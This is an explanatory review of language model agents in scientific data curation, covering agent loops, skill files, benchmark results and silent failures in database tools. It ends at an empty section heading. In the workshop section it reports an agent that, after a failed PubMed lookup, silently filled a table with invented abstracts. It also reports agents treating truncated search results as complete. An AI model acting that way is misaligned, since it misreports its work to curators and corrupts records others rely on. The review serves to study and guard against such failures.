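# Language model agents for scientific data curation: what they do reliably, how they fail and how curators should check them

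## What scientific data curation involves and how a coding agent does it

Scientific data curation is the work of collecting, extracting, standardising, cleaning and joining scientific data so that other people can rely on it. A curator has training in the field and is responsible for the correctness of the records in a database or dataset. Many work for public databases. UniProt holds records on proteins, PomBase covers the genes of fission yeast, and the Gene Ontology Consortium assigns functions to genes across the tree of life.

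Since about 2025, curators have begun to hand parts of this work to agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, running code, calling other programs and acting on the results. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Antigravity from Google are coding agents, built mainly for programmers, but their abilities also suit data work. *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) announced two additions for scientists on 1 December 2026, one for building datasets from papers and one for checking citations. Pulling measurements out of PDF tables and spreadsheets with many tabs can take weeks, and *Google Antigravity Adds Citation Checks and Data Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's claim that the dataset tool cuts this to hours. That is a vendor's estimate of speed and does not cover how many of the resulting records are right.

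### What a curator produces

In literature curation, a curator reads the full text of a paper, identifies the genes, proteins or cells it concerns, and attaches facts to them. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished record as an association with four parts: an entity, a standard term, the kind of evidence, and the source. One PomBase record links a histone (a protein that packages DNA) to the term "chromatin-protein adaptor activity" (GO:0140463). The histone recruits a second protein, Crb2, when the cell responds to DNA damage. The evidence code means "inferred from mutant phenotype" (the claim rests on what happened in a mutant), and the source is a single numbered publication.

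Suppose a curator wants a table of how fasting changes gene expression (the degree to which cells switch a gene on) in the mouse liver. The findings are in 50 papers and their supplementary files. Each row of the table will list a gene, the length of the fast, the size of the change, a p-value, and the paper and table the numbers came from.

The curator starts by finding the papers. A keyword search returns far too many, so the curator sorts them, a step called triage. At least 90% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, fall outside the scope of the UniProt database, and at most 2–3% are suitable for curation. The next step, extraction, is seldom as simple as copying one sentence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* that the evidence is scattered across long text, dense tables and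 figures, so one record may require reasoning across several fragments. In the fasting job, a spreadsheet might give the numbers while only the methods section gives the length of the fast.

The curator then maps each paper's wording to standard terms. For example, "p53" and "LFS1" both refer to the gene TP53, so the table needs one name and one database identifier for it. Next, the curator cleans and joins the data. If one paper reports that expression in fasted animals was 2.0 times that in fed animals, and another reports a log2 fold change of 1.0 for the same comparison, the results are the same, because log2 of 2 is 1. Unless the curator converts them to a common scale, the joined column mixes two kinds of number. Finally, the curator checks the data against the original papers and publishes it with the provenance of each value, which records where the value came from and what the curator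 did to it.

### Why errors matter

Other researchers build on a published table without rereading its sources. Wood and colleagues report that in the Gene Ontology, 1.2 million associations that curators made by hand from experiments support more than a billion others inferred for related genes. Each handmade association therefore supports more than 800 inferred ones on average, and a mistake in it spreads to genes that nobody has studied directly.

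Karp (2026), in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, counted the corrections curators made to ten microbial genomes whose starting annotations came largely from automatic pipelines and other databases. Curators changed about a quarter of some 26,000 protein annotations. Many edits only tidied the wording, but Karp estimated from samples that 13% of the proteins in an average genome received a name that changed the information about their function, ranging from 5.3% in a strain of *Streptococcus pneumoniae* to 22.7% in one of *Staphylococcus aureus*. Karp, whose group maintains BioCyc, treated the curators' version as correct, so these figures measure how much curators change and are not an independent error rate.

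Wood and colleagues describe a deep-learning study that predicted functions for 295 *Escherichia coli* enzymes it treated as uncharacterised. Experts who reviewed the predictions found that about 30% were already in UniProt, and they could refute another 60% using the literature or the biological context.

Curators also make mistakes. *Advancing FAIR data management through AI-assisted curation of morphological data matrices* (Berardini, 2026) lists typing errors, inconsistent formatting and missing metadata among the common faults of manual curation. Even a record entered without error can go out of date. Biologists first described the protein TCF25 as a switch for genes, but later found that it takes part in quality control at the ribosome, where cells make proteins. Language models tend to repeat the outdated account in such cases because older papers often outnumber the corrections.

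### Why curators want help, and how the tools changed

Wood and colleagues estimate that roughly 100 to 200 professional curators worldwide work full time extracting findings from the literature. Europe PMC, a literature database, holds about 37 million article records. Wood and colleagues suggest that 3–6% of papers contain something a curated database could use. That would be about 1.1 to 2.2 million papers, though they give the total as two to three million. Curators have already dealt with a good part of these, but even one million papers would be 5,000 for each of 200 curators. The number of papers grows every year, while funding declines.

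Software has helped with parts of the job for decades. Before 2022, curators used text mining to mark gene names or sort papers by relevance. These tools relied on dictionaries, hand-written rules and, later, trained language models such as BERT. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, developers could put an article and an instruction into a prompt and get back structured facts. The model could not look anything up, so it answered only from the prompt and its training. Retrieval-augmented generation added a search step that fetches relevant passages or curation guidelines and places them in the prompt. GOFlowLLM, one of the systems that Wood and colleagues review, takes a model through the flowcharts that Gene Ontology curators use for microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules. It processed 6,996 articles in 56.7 hours and proposed 1,826 annotations. Curators who examined a sample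 agreed with the chosen term in 86.7% of cases. Agents can also query a database, write a program, detect that the program failed and try again.

Wood and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that several databases were testing agents for a first pass over papers, but none had published results. They knew of no major curated database that accepted AI-extracted facts without human review. They also observed that the main cost of developing such a system is evaluating it, which still depends on people rating the output. Agents thus shift some of the curators' work from extraction to checking, and many organisations expect productivity to fall for a while as they adopt them. Other fields are cautious too. *Harnessing automation and AI tools to advance data curation* (Macneil, 2026) reports from a meeting of repositories, including some for crystallography and archaeology, that simple rule-based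 automation is often sufficient and easier to set up than AI.

### How the agent loop works

A coding agent uses four parts to handle a small request from the fasting job, such as "In the supplementary spreadsheet of paper 17, find the genes whose expression at least doubled, and save them as a table." The model, for example Claude Opus 4.6, takes in text and produces text. The harness, for example Claude Code, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, context management and feedback. Tools are the programs and database interfaces that the agent can call, such as a command line or a search of PubMed. A skill is a folder with a written procedure that the agent loads when a task needs it. OBO Academy's *Skills for Biocuration Workflows* compares a skill to a recipe.

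*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle of OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the curator's request. The model's output is then either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here it would probably be a request to run a command that prints the sheet names and the first few rows. The harness runs the command, appends the printed text to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

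The prompt now contains a column of gene names and a column of log2 fold changes. The model writes a short script that keeps every row with a log2 fold change of 1 or more, and the harness saves the script and runs it. If the script stops with an error, the harness adds the error text to the prompt, and the model usually writes a repaired script next. If the script works, the model may request the row count and first few lines of the new file. It then writes a closing message, such as "I saved 412 genes to paper17_up.csv", which ends the turn because it contains no tool call.

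Only the printed rows entered the prompt. If the notation in paper 17 changed at row 9,000, the script processed the rows from there on without the model having received any of them. The agent's closing message doesn't show that the table is right either. In Bolin's description, the message means that the agent treats the work as complete and returns control to the user, and the basic loop contains no test of whether the table is right. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* names three phases, gathering context, acting and verifying, but the model chooses what each step requires, so the verification can be a full recount or a glance at ten rows. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) therefore includes a verifier in its list of a harness's parts. The verifier tests the result without relying on the model's own report.

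The prompt also has a maximum size, called the context window, and 50 papers with their spreadsheets can fill it. The harness then replaces the history with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear when this happens. If a curator typed "liver only, ignore the muscle samples" at the start, the agent could lose that rule by paper 30.

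The harness can matter as well as the model. *SkVM* (2026) notes that some harnesses can run several subordinate agents at once, while others work only in sequence. *Material Database Agent* (2026), a system that builds databases from materials science papers, runs OpenAI's models in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code. Its developers attribute any difference in results to the models, since both harnesses support the same workflow. That inference is weak when comparing the two companies' models, because each company's models ran only in its own harness.

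Gene Ontology curators tried all this at a four-hour workshop in April 2026, described in *Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026). The 37 participants used Claude Code through a web browser, and the agents made 5,816 tool calls. Nearly half were commands and scripts, and 13% were lookups of ontology terms. Compaction occurred in 32 participants' sessions. In the last exercise, the curators directed the agent to edit a biological pathway on a test server and watched the diagram change in their usual editing program. Nine of them went on to build new pathway models beyond the exercises.

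### How to describe and score the output

An ontology is a controlled vocabulary whose terms have identifiers, definitions and logical relations to one another. In ChEBI, an ontology of small molecules, water has the identifier CHEBI:15377. A validator is a deterministic program that tests output against fixed rules. For example, it would reject a record that pairs CHEBI:15377 with the label "glucose".

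Scoring an agent takes a gold standard, a set of answers on which experts have agreed. For the fasting job, two curators might read ten of the papers independently, settle their differences and end up with 200 rows. Suppose the agent produces 180 rows from the same ten papers and 162 of them match. Precision is the share of produced records that are right, and recall is the share of the records that should exist that the agent produced:

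precision = 162 / 180 = 0.90

recall = 162 / 200 = 0.81

Many studies combine precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.85. F1 doesn't distinguish wrong rows from missing ones. A curator can find the 18 wrong rows by checking the agent's rows against the papers, but the 38 missing rows are not in the table. Wood and colleagues report that FuncFetch, a workflow that used the older model GPT-4 to collect facts about enzymes, reached a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.64 for the substrates of one enzyme family. This recall means it missed more than a third of what the curators had recorded. Faults in the gold standard also affect both precision and recall, since a true finding that the experts overlooked counts against the agent.

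### Failures that give no warning

Suppose the spreadsheet of paper 17 has 12,000 rows and lists very small p-values as "<0.001". A script that converts this column to numbers stops with an error at the first such entry, and the agent can read the error and repair the script. But if the script uses a common option that turns unreadable entries into blanks, it continues. When it then keeps only rows with a p-value below 0.05, the blanks fail the test, so it drops every gene marked "<0.001". These are the genes with the strongest statistical evidence. The script finishes, the table looks tidy, and the agent reports a plausible number of genes. This is a silent failure, an error that leaves the output looking normal and gives the user no warning.

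At the Gene Ontology workshop, red error text alarmed many participants, although it mostly showed the agent trying a command, failing and correcting itself. Carbon and colleagues counted 57 misused tool calls, about 1% of the total. The serious fault, which produced no error text, occurred in an exercise where the agent had to add the abstracts of listed papers to a table. Many participants noticed that the abstracts were plausible but were not the real ones. The session logs later showed that the connection to PubMed had sometimes failed to authenticate. The agent had then switched to another interface, which returned truncated results, and had filled the gaps with text generated from its training data, without telling the user. The organisers normally pair lookups with validators that check the agent's output before the loop ends, but they had left these out of the workshop for simplicity,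 expecting the lookups to be enough.

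## What a skill file adds to an agent

At the Gene Ontology workshop, agents filled gaps in a table with invented abstracts. A curator can write a rule against this, such as leaving a cell empty if PubMed returns nothing. Putting the rule in a skill file saves the curator from retyping it for each job.

### What the folder contains and when the agent reads it

A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. This file starts with a short header that names the skill and describes when to use it. The instructions follow in plain text, which a curator can read and edit without programming. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

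The harness loads these parts at different times, an arrangement developers call progressive disclosure. At the start of a session, it puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt. When a request seems to fit a description, the model generates a call to load the full SKILL.md, and the harness adds it to the prompt. The agent opens a reference document only if the instructions point to it. It runs a script like any other command, so usually only the script's printed output enters the prompt.

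Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, measured how much room this saves in their library of 163 skills. The descriptions total 14,246 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), about 7% of a 200,000-token context window. The full instructions total about 483,000 tokens and the reference documents another 2.5 million, so the whole library would not fit. The library's documentation includes 46 example workflows, which typically use ten skills each. The instructions for a typical workflow fill about a quarter of the window, but 29 of the 46 workflows would overflow it if the agent opened all of their reference documents.

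The drawback of this saving is that the model has to choose a skill from its description alone, and a typical description is 67 tokens long. A warning on the second page of the instructions can't influence the choice.

### A skill for the fasting job

A curator who wants the table of fasting effects in mouse liver might write this invented skill:

```
---
name: fasting-liver-expression
description: Extract fasted-versus-fed changes in gene expression in
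  mouse liver from a paper and its supplementary tables. Not for
  other tissues or species.
---
SCOPE
- Use only comparisons of fasted with fed mice, in liver.

A skill file can give an agent specific steps for extracting data from a paper. For example, the agent may have to read the methods section first and record how many hours the subjects fasted. It then lists all the sheets, and all non-numeric entries in the columns it needs. Finally, it extracts the rows with `scripts/extract.py` instead of retyping the numbers.

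A skill file can give an agent rules for recording data from papers. For example, the agent should store each change as log2(fasted/fed), converting other forms, and write "unclear" if the paper does not give the scale or direction. It should copy p-values as printed, including "<0.001".

STOP CONDITIONS
- If a file does not open or a lookup fails, report it and stop.
  Never supply a value from memory.

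VALIDATOR
- Run: python scripts/check.py out.csv
- Call the table finished only if the command prints "0 errors".
```

The words "not for other tissues or species" keep the agent from loading the skill for a muscle dataset. The scope line is meant to keep muscle rows out of the table when a paper reports liver and muscle in the same spreadsheet. If compaction removes this rule from the prompt during a long session, the agent can read the file again, which it can't do with a remark the curator typed at the start.

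An agent that skips the methods section may guess how long the subjects fasted or leave that field blank. If the agent lists the non-numeric entries before writing a filter, it will see values such as "<0.001" and any change of notation at row 9,000. The extraction script treats all 50 papers the same way and avoids the errors a model can make when it copies thousands of numbers as text.

The log2 rule keeps ratios and logarithms out of the same column and fixes the direction of the comparison. If expression doubles during a fast, log2(fasted/fed) is 1, but a paper that divides fed by fasted will print −1 for the same gene. Without the rule, the agent would record a rise as a fall. The agent can also answer "unclear" instead of guessing. Copying p-values as printed keeps the genes marked "<0.001" in the table, and the stop condition rules out invented values like those at the workshop.

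The validator might check that every gene identifier exists and matches its name, that the length of the fast is a number, and that every row cites a paper and table. It would still accept a row that pairs a valid gene with a number from the wrong column. The skill file also can't force the agent to run the validator, so the curator needs a harness that runs it itself before accepting the agent's final message.

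### How much skills raise scores

Measuring the effect of a skill requires running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 86 tasks from many professions and ran 84 of them. Each task had data files, an instruction written by a person, and a test program that passed or failed the result. The instruction never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to find them. Over 7,308 runs with seven combinations of model and harness, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 percentage points before rounding. The pass rate fell on 16 tasks.

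The revised *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 87 tasks, newer models and 18 combinations. With skill files, the average rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The 14 natural-science tasks improved most, from 42.0% to 70.8%.

One task shows where such a gain can come from. Agents had to use US Geological Survey data to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. With the skill, which gave the Survey's standard distribution (Log-Pearson Type III) and the function calls to fit it, 68.5% passed. The agents could already write code, but without the skill they did not apply the field's convention, and much of what a curator knows is of this kind.

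The average gain probably overstates how much skills help in general. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they took skills from the top quarter for quality. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on their 12-point scale, against 6.2 for public skills. They also had no control in which the agent received irrelevant text of the same length. Thirteen tasks in the revised version had lower pass rates with skills, but these losses are also uncertain, since the largest, 7.4 percentage points, is a difference of four runs out of 54 per condition.

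Newer models still benefit from skill files. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a rerun updated on 19 November 2026, shows gains of 17.6 to 25.4 points for ten of its 36 entries. These seem to be the ten largest gains. The best score with skills was 69.8%, so even the leading agent failed about three in ten tasks when it had suitable instructions.

*M4Bench* (2026) is closer to curation because its agents derive data from electronic health records. Over 28 tasks, skills raised the average score of Claude Opus from 0.800 to 0.883 and that of Claude Sonnet from 0.694 to 0.851. The 95% intervals for both gains exclude zero. Sonnet, the weaker model, gained more, and it scored higher with skills than Opus did without them.

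Short skills seem to work better than long ones. In the revised SkillsBench, tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 points and tasks with standard-length skills gained 21.5, while those with the longest skills gained 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained about half as much as tasks with two or three. But each group contains different tasks, and the group with the longest skills has only five. Nobody reran a task with a shortened version of its skill, so length itself may not be the cause.

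### High scores without a comparison

BixBench is a set of questions that agents answer by analysing real biological datasets. It tests data analysis rather than curation, but people often cite it as evidence of what agents can do with scientific data. The original study reported a best accuracy of about 21%. Phylo, which sells its own biology agent, examined the wrong answers and found that many were due to faults in the benchmark (*Evaluating AI Agents in Biology*, 2026). Some questions lacked the information needed to reach the expected answer, and some expected answers were wrong, for instance because the reference analysis had normalised data that had already been normalised.

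Phylo removed or repaired flawed questions and published 50 as BixBench-Verified-50. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 39.5% on the full BixBench set and 65.3% on these 50. The agent was the same, so the rise came from the questions, though some of it may reflect which ones Phylo happened to sample.

Zhang's *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* tested three set-ups with scientific skills installed. Without web access, GPT-5.4 answered 44 of the 50 questions correctly (88%) and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 42 (84%). GPT-5.5, which had web access and a second skill library, answered 49 (98%). None of the set-ups ran without skills, so the scores don't measure how much the skills contributed. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* reports 92% for the company's own agent and calls the benchmark saturated. Scores this high leave little room to detect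 a benefit from skills.

GPT-5.5 missed only one question, which used a data file that scored the effect of switching off each gene. The agent correlated the scores as they stood, but the expected answer required reversing their sign so that a higher number meant a more essential gene. A single decision rule in a skill could have settled which reading was intended.

### Whether a model can write the skill

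Having a model write skills saves an expert's time, but it lowered pass rates in both versions of SkillsBench. In the first version, agents wrote down the relevant procedures themselves before solving each task, and their pass rate was on average 1.3 points lower than with no skill. The revised version used a separate session to write the skills and a fresh one to solve the task, and pass rates fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

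Li and colleagues examined some of these runs closely. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the agent never opened or mentioned the generated skill. Claude Code sometimes used up the session writing the skill. When an agent did use its skill, it repeated the skill's mistakes. One generated skill listed millimetres as the unit for a 3D scan's coordinates, and the agent ran the bundled conversion, so the mass it reported differed from the expected value by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the assumption was defensible, but the agent had never checked it.

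Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested whether some parts of a model-written skill help while others hurt. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrote one skill for each of four kinds of work: preparing data, querying databases, statistics and reporting. Huang then deleted sections and compared the results across five conditions. Each condition was run three times on 56 tasks with nine model configurations, for a total of 7,560 runs. Two further conditions served as controls.

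| Text added to the task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Core procedure | 67.5% |
| Core procedure and worked examples | 68.5% |
| Core procedure and reference notes | 67.3% |
| Full skill | 67.5% |
| Full skill, plus a sentence giving the task priority | 68.7% |
| Irrelevant text on office supplies, same length as the full skill | 66.9% |

No component reliably helped or hurt. The worked examples did slightly better and the reference notes slightly worse, but differences this small could easily arise by chance. The full skill made the average prompt about four and a half times as long and did no better than the text on office supplies.

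The figure for data preparation, the stage nearest to curation, fell from 57.1% without a skill to 50.8% with the full one. This too could be chance, and the irrelevant text lowered the figure almost as much, to 52.4%. Some of the failures had a recognisable cause. One task was to fill in missing ages with the median, but with the reference notes in the prompt, the agent followed their advice to copy the value from the row above. This completed the column with believable ages, but many of them were wrong.

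Huang's experiment used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They received the whole skill in one prompt and could not run code, so the study didn't test loading on demand or an agent's ability to correct itself. It also had no expert-written skill for comparison. The results make a moderate average benefit unlikely in that setting, but they don't rule out an average benefit of one to three points.

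### Two ways to build a library

Kassis and colleagues usually start from a model's draft as well. They review the text by hand, run the workflow if they have the software for it, and revise the text as users report problems. Their library ranges from genomics to study design, and one skill documents 78 databases. Many of the rules guard against errors that leave the output looking normal. For example, 100 cells from each of three mice count as three replicates, not 300. Kassis and colleagues have not tested whether the library as a whole improves an agent's work.

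*SKILLFOUNDRY* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates nearly the whole process. The system searches repositories, documentation and papers and compiles what it finds into skills with stated inputs, outputs and steps. It then runs each skill, using artificial data if the real resource is expensive or unreliable. If a skill fails, the system repairs and reruns it until it passes, or drops it. At the time of the study, the library held 286 skills from 394 resources. Passing shows that a skill runs as described, but not that it uses the right scientific method.

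Shen and colleagues tested how skills affect results. On MoSciBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis with six datasets, the same coding agent averaged 61.2% without skills and 66.7% with them. The datasets are small, and several of the gains seem to be one or two more correct answers. The gain was larger when SkillFoundry built a skill for one job, labelling the cell types in a dataset of 228,635 cells from developing human hearts. Codex labelled 68.5% of the cells correctly without the skill and 82.9% with it. SpatialAgent, a specialised agent that drew on an outside reference dataset, reached 87.1%.

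In another test, the biomedical agent Biomni had to link genetic data to disease-relevant cells. Without the skill, it often left out the setting that filters the data, so the program scored noisy genes. With the skill, two of three runs matched the experts' output exactly.

It is unclear why these skills helped when the model-written ones in SkillsBench did harm. Access to good sources can't fully explain this, because Huang's skill-writing agent could also do research first. The difference may be that SkillFoundry's skills had to work when run, but no study has compared tested and untested skills on the same tasks. A curator who lets a model draft a skill would benefit from testing the model on a few papers with known answers, both with and without the skill.

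### Optional advice and compulsory steps

Agents do not always follow the skills they load. In the first version of SkillsBench, Codex often acknowledged a skill and then solved the task without following it. Vals AI found that GPT-5.5 referred to skill files far more often in Codex than in OpenHands, an open-source harness, yet scored about 62% in both. Agents also skip rules during long runs, even ones they followed at the start.

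Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, compared optional guidance with compulsory guidance. They studied training data for machine learning, which is a different job from curating scientific records. Claude Code had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000. A fixed program trained a model on those examples and scored the model, and the agent had ten attempts per session to improve the score.

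Without guidance, the agent mostly adjusted how much data it took from each source. Only 27% of its attempts used a new kind of selection method. Kang and colleagues then gave it a library of skill cards, each summarising a method from a research paper, and suggested that it consult them. The share rose to 38%, but the best score did not improve. When the prompt required the agent to choose a published method, adapt it and implement it in every attempt, the share reached 67% and the best score rose from 34.0 to 34.9.

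The average score rose much less, from 33.7 to 34.0, and sessions under this rule ranged from 32.6 to 34.9. A second compulsory procedure required the agent to cite evidence and write a hypothesis before each attempt. The agent cited evidence in 91% of attempts, up from 57%, but its average score dropped to 32.9. Compulsory steps changed the agent's behavior more reliably than they improved its scores. In a curation skill, the instruction "run the validator" is likely to have more effect than "consider checking the identifiers", but it helps only if the validator tests the right thing.

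### Other ways a skill goes wrong

An agent can load the wrong skill. Kassis and colleagues compared the wording of the skill descriptions in the library on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). Most descriptions were not worded much like any other, but those of two chemistry toolkits scored 0.40. Two skills for making diagrams scored 0.36, and neither description mentions the other skill. Elsewhere in the library, 33 descriptions direct the agent to another skill when it fits better. Kassis and colleagues recommend installing only the skills a project needs, although they have not tested whether this improves selection.

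Most measurements avoid this problem by design. In SkillsBench, each task came with only the skills chosen for it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that in practice an agent picks from the library the user has installed, and often carries over memory from earlier work. Its developers plan to test both but have so far published only the design. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* found that performance drops under more realistic conditions, and that rewriting the skills for the task recovers much of the loss if the original skills were reasonably relevant. With retrieved and refined skills, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 57.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

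Ambiguous rules are harder to notice. Phylo found that some BixBench questions asked about "benign" genetic variants without specifying whether "likely benign" ones counted. A curation skill with the rule "keep benign variants" has the same gap. An agent could include likely benign variants from one paper and omit them from the next, and both tables would look correct. A rule can also be too rigid. Li and colleagues found that some skills led agents to use heavy procedures on tasks a simpler method would have solved. They recommend that a skill state its limits and offer a simpler fallback.

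Commands go out of date as well. If a database renames the field "gene_symbol" to "symbol", a script that still uses the old name may stop with an error, which the agent can repair, or it may write an empty column and continue. SkillsBench can't show how often this happens, because its tasks run in fixed software environments. A curator can catch many such changes by rerunning the skill now and then on a paper whose correct rows are already known.

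A skill from a public collection can contain malicious instructions or code, so a curator should read every file in it before installing it.

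## Fetching records from scientific databases

The skill for the fasting job requires the agent to stop if a lookup fails. That rule doesn't apply when a lookup appears to succeed but returns only part of the answer.

### The path of one request

To fetch records from a database, the agent generates a tool call, such as a search for mouse liver proteins. A wrapper turns this call into a request to the database's API, the interface that programs use to query it. The API sends the database's reply to the wrapper, which simplifies it and passes it to the agent.

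Suppose the curator wants to add protein descriptions to the fasting table and asks the agent to fetch the record of every mouse protein found in the liver. The query matches 10,000 records. To limit the load on its servers, the interface returns only the first 1,000, along with the total and a token for requesting the next page. The wrapper copies the 1,000 records into a list and drops the total and the token. The agent saves the list and writes, "I saved the records for mouse liver proteins."

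The file lacks 90% of the records, but a validator would pass it because each of the 1,000 records it contains is correct. When the agent joins the file to the fasting table, most of the proteins get a blank description, and a reader could conclude that nobody has described them. The 1,000 records are also not a random sample. If the interface sorts by date of entry, they are the oldest records and probably overrepresent well-studied proteins.

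Other information can be missing by the end of the same path. The database may never have recorded the detail the curator needs. The interface may omit fields that the website shows, or fail to apply a filter. The wrapper may drop more fields, the harness may shorten a long reply before it reaches the prompt, and the agent may misread what remains. The missing information is often a qualifier, a detail that limits what a record means, such as the species, the unit or the kind of evidence.

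### Results cut short

The limits in this example are realistic. ToolUniverse, a library for agents such as Codex and Antigravity, has more than 1,264 scientific tools, according to its *AI Agent Skills*. One of its wrappers searches ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials. The source code shows that this wrapper requests 10 studies unless the agent gives a number, and reduces any number above 1,000 to 1,000. The agent can fetch the rest by sending the token for the next page. The reply includes the total number of matching studies only if the request sets `countTotal` to true, according to Microsoft's *Clinical Trials (Independent Publisher) (Preview)*, which documents a connector to the register.

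Agents do not always request the remaining results when a tool returns only some of them. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined session logs from software that connects coding agents to project trackers and similar services. Oversized replies were common, occurring in 37% of calls to one tool, but no agent requested a second part. The logs come from a single deployment, and nobody has confirmed the finding elsewhere. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes the same error with a search tool that returns at most five results. The tool's description states the limit, but when the search returns five calendar events, the model treats them as the complete list.

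Harnesses also truncate long tool output. *TurnCost* (2026) found signs of truncation in 0.92% of 56,164 tool replies from coding agents, but they appeared in 367 of 600 runs. A curation job with hundreds of tool calls could easily include a truncated reply.

Agents are less likely to act on an incomplete search result when the limit is noted in the result itself than when it is stated only in the tool's description. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a named passenger's flight when two reservations matched the name. When the search returned one reservation and no hint of another, the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models) went ahead in 93–100% of runs. This fell to 38–81% when the tool's description stated that it returns only the first match, and to 3–14% when there was a note in the result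 itself. When the result included a total of two, these models looked up the other reservation and never cancelled, but earlier models still went ahead in 54% of runs.

Although the comparison involved cancelling a flight rather than curating data, it suggests that a wrapper should return the total number of matching records with every result, not just mention a limit in its description.

Models also differ in how often they tell the user that a search may be incomplete. *MExAS* (2026) asked agents to find every matching document in large collections. Opus 5.5 acknowledged possible gaps in 72 of 100 runs, and Codex with GPT-6 models did so in 16 of 200.

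### The ToolUniverse audit

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examines such losses in 15 scientific databases that agents can reach through ToolUniverse. It defines a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns information that is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task, without adequate notice to the user or agent.

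A language model compared each database's website, interface documentation, wrapper and reported bugs, and listed places where they seemed to disagree. It then wrote queries to expose each suspected fault, and an agent ran each query several times. Two of the three authors reviewed the results by hand, repeating the calls, and confirmed 91 failures out of 198 test cases.

Singh and colleagues assigned the failures to seven locations:

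| Where the failure starts | Example |
|---|---|
| The database itself | ChIP-Atlas, which maps where proteins bind DNA, files the phosphorylated form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3 |
| The interface lacks a function | The ChIP-Atlas website can compare binding between samples, but the interface cannot |
| The interface offers part of a function | BiGG Models, a collection of metabolic models, shows a model's organism in website searches but returns an empty field to programs |
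| The wrapper lacks a function | The interface of AMPSphere, a peptide database, returns database-wide statistics, but ToolUniverse has no tool for them |
| The wrapper passes on part of the data | The interface of BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, returns quality scores for each genome, but the wrapper drops them |
| The agent cannot use the output | No confirmed case |
| The agent misreads the output | The agent took a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 for a raw count |

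The score in the last row measures statistical significance and is not a count. It equals −10 × log10(q), where q is a p-value corrected for multiple testing, so a score of 500 means q = 10⁻⁵⁰.

Of the 91 failures, 52 started at the interface and 25 at the wrapper. The other 14 began in the database, in the agent's reading of the output, or at a point Singh and colleagues could not determine. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking (20). The agent generally reported explicit errors, such as a refused login, but often gave no warning that results might be truncated.

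The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB) holds more than 61,000 entries on the structures of molecules and cells. A search through ToolUniverse returned at most 1,000, so a broad search could miss more than 98% of the database. Singh and colleagues describe this cap as a limit of the interface in one place and as a wrapper fault in another. If the wrapper is at fault, a coding agent can get round the cap by writing its own request to the interface.

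The ClinicalTrials.gov website marks trials that have no posted results. The wrapper returned an empty list of outcomes with a success status and no such mark, so the agent couldn't tell an unreported trial from a lookup that had missed the data. In another case, the agent had to find trials that had violated FDAAA 801, a US law on reporting results. It searched for "FDAAA 801 violations" and got an empty reply; the search term that works is "FDAAA 801".

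CIViC collects evidence on what genetic variants mean for cancer patients. Its evidence items each record a finding from a source, and its assertions combine several items. The output available to the agent might not make this distinction clear, so a curator who built a table from it could count an assertion and the items it is based on as independent support. A search for a broad disease might also miss evidence filed under its subtypes, though the website's advanced search can include them.

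The 46% figure (91 of 198) doesn't measure how often ordinary requests fail, because each test case targeted a fault that the model had already flagged as possible, and Singh and colleagues chose the 15 databases because they had documented candidates. The agent also ran on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. A stronger model might misread fewer replies, but it still wouldn't receive a field that the wrapper drops. The split between interface and wrapper is also approximate. The audit attributes one failure, in a database of cell images, to the agent's reading, but describes the cause as a field that the wrapper omitted.

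ToolUniverse also handles a limit well in one of its tools, which counts trials by status or phase but can't restrict the count to one disease. The tool's description in ToolUniverse's *Clinicaltrials Gov Tools* states this limit and names another tool that can count trials for a single disease. If an agent tries to restrict the count anyway, the tool returns an error.

### Filters that the interface ignores

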